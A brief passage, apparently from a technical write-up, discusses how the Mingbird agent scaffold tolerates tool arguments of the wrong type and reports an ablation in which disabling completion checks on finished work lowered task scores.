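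Tolerant parsing handles small differences without repairing the scaffold. Wang and Huang added a step to Mingbird that converts tool arguments of the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number. The version in their main comparison predates this step, so Mingbird's lead over other scaffolds there isn't evidence that the step helps. Such conversions are fairly safe because the intended value is clear, but ignoring an unknown field, as Pi's edit tool now does, is riskier.

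Checks on the finished work are perhaps more valuable, because they don't depend on how a model writes its calls. When a model submits its work as finished, Mingbird runs checks on the working directory and rejects the submission if they fail. Turning off five of its six completion checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% range of 0.064 to 0.246. The test covered 18 tasks that weren't used in the design, though Wang and Huang wrote both the scaffold and the tasks. A check for a missing file would work the same way after a model swap, and it would also give an unattended agent one of its few reliable scores.
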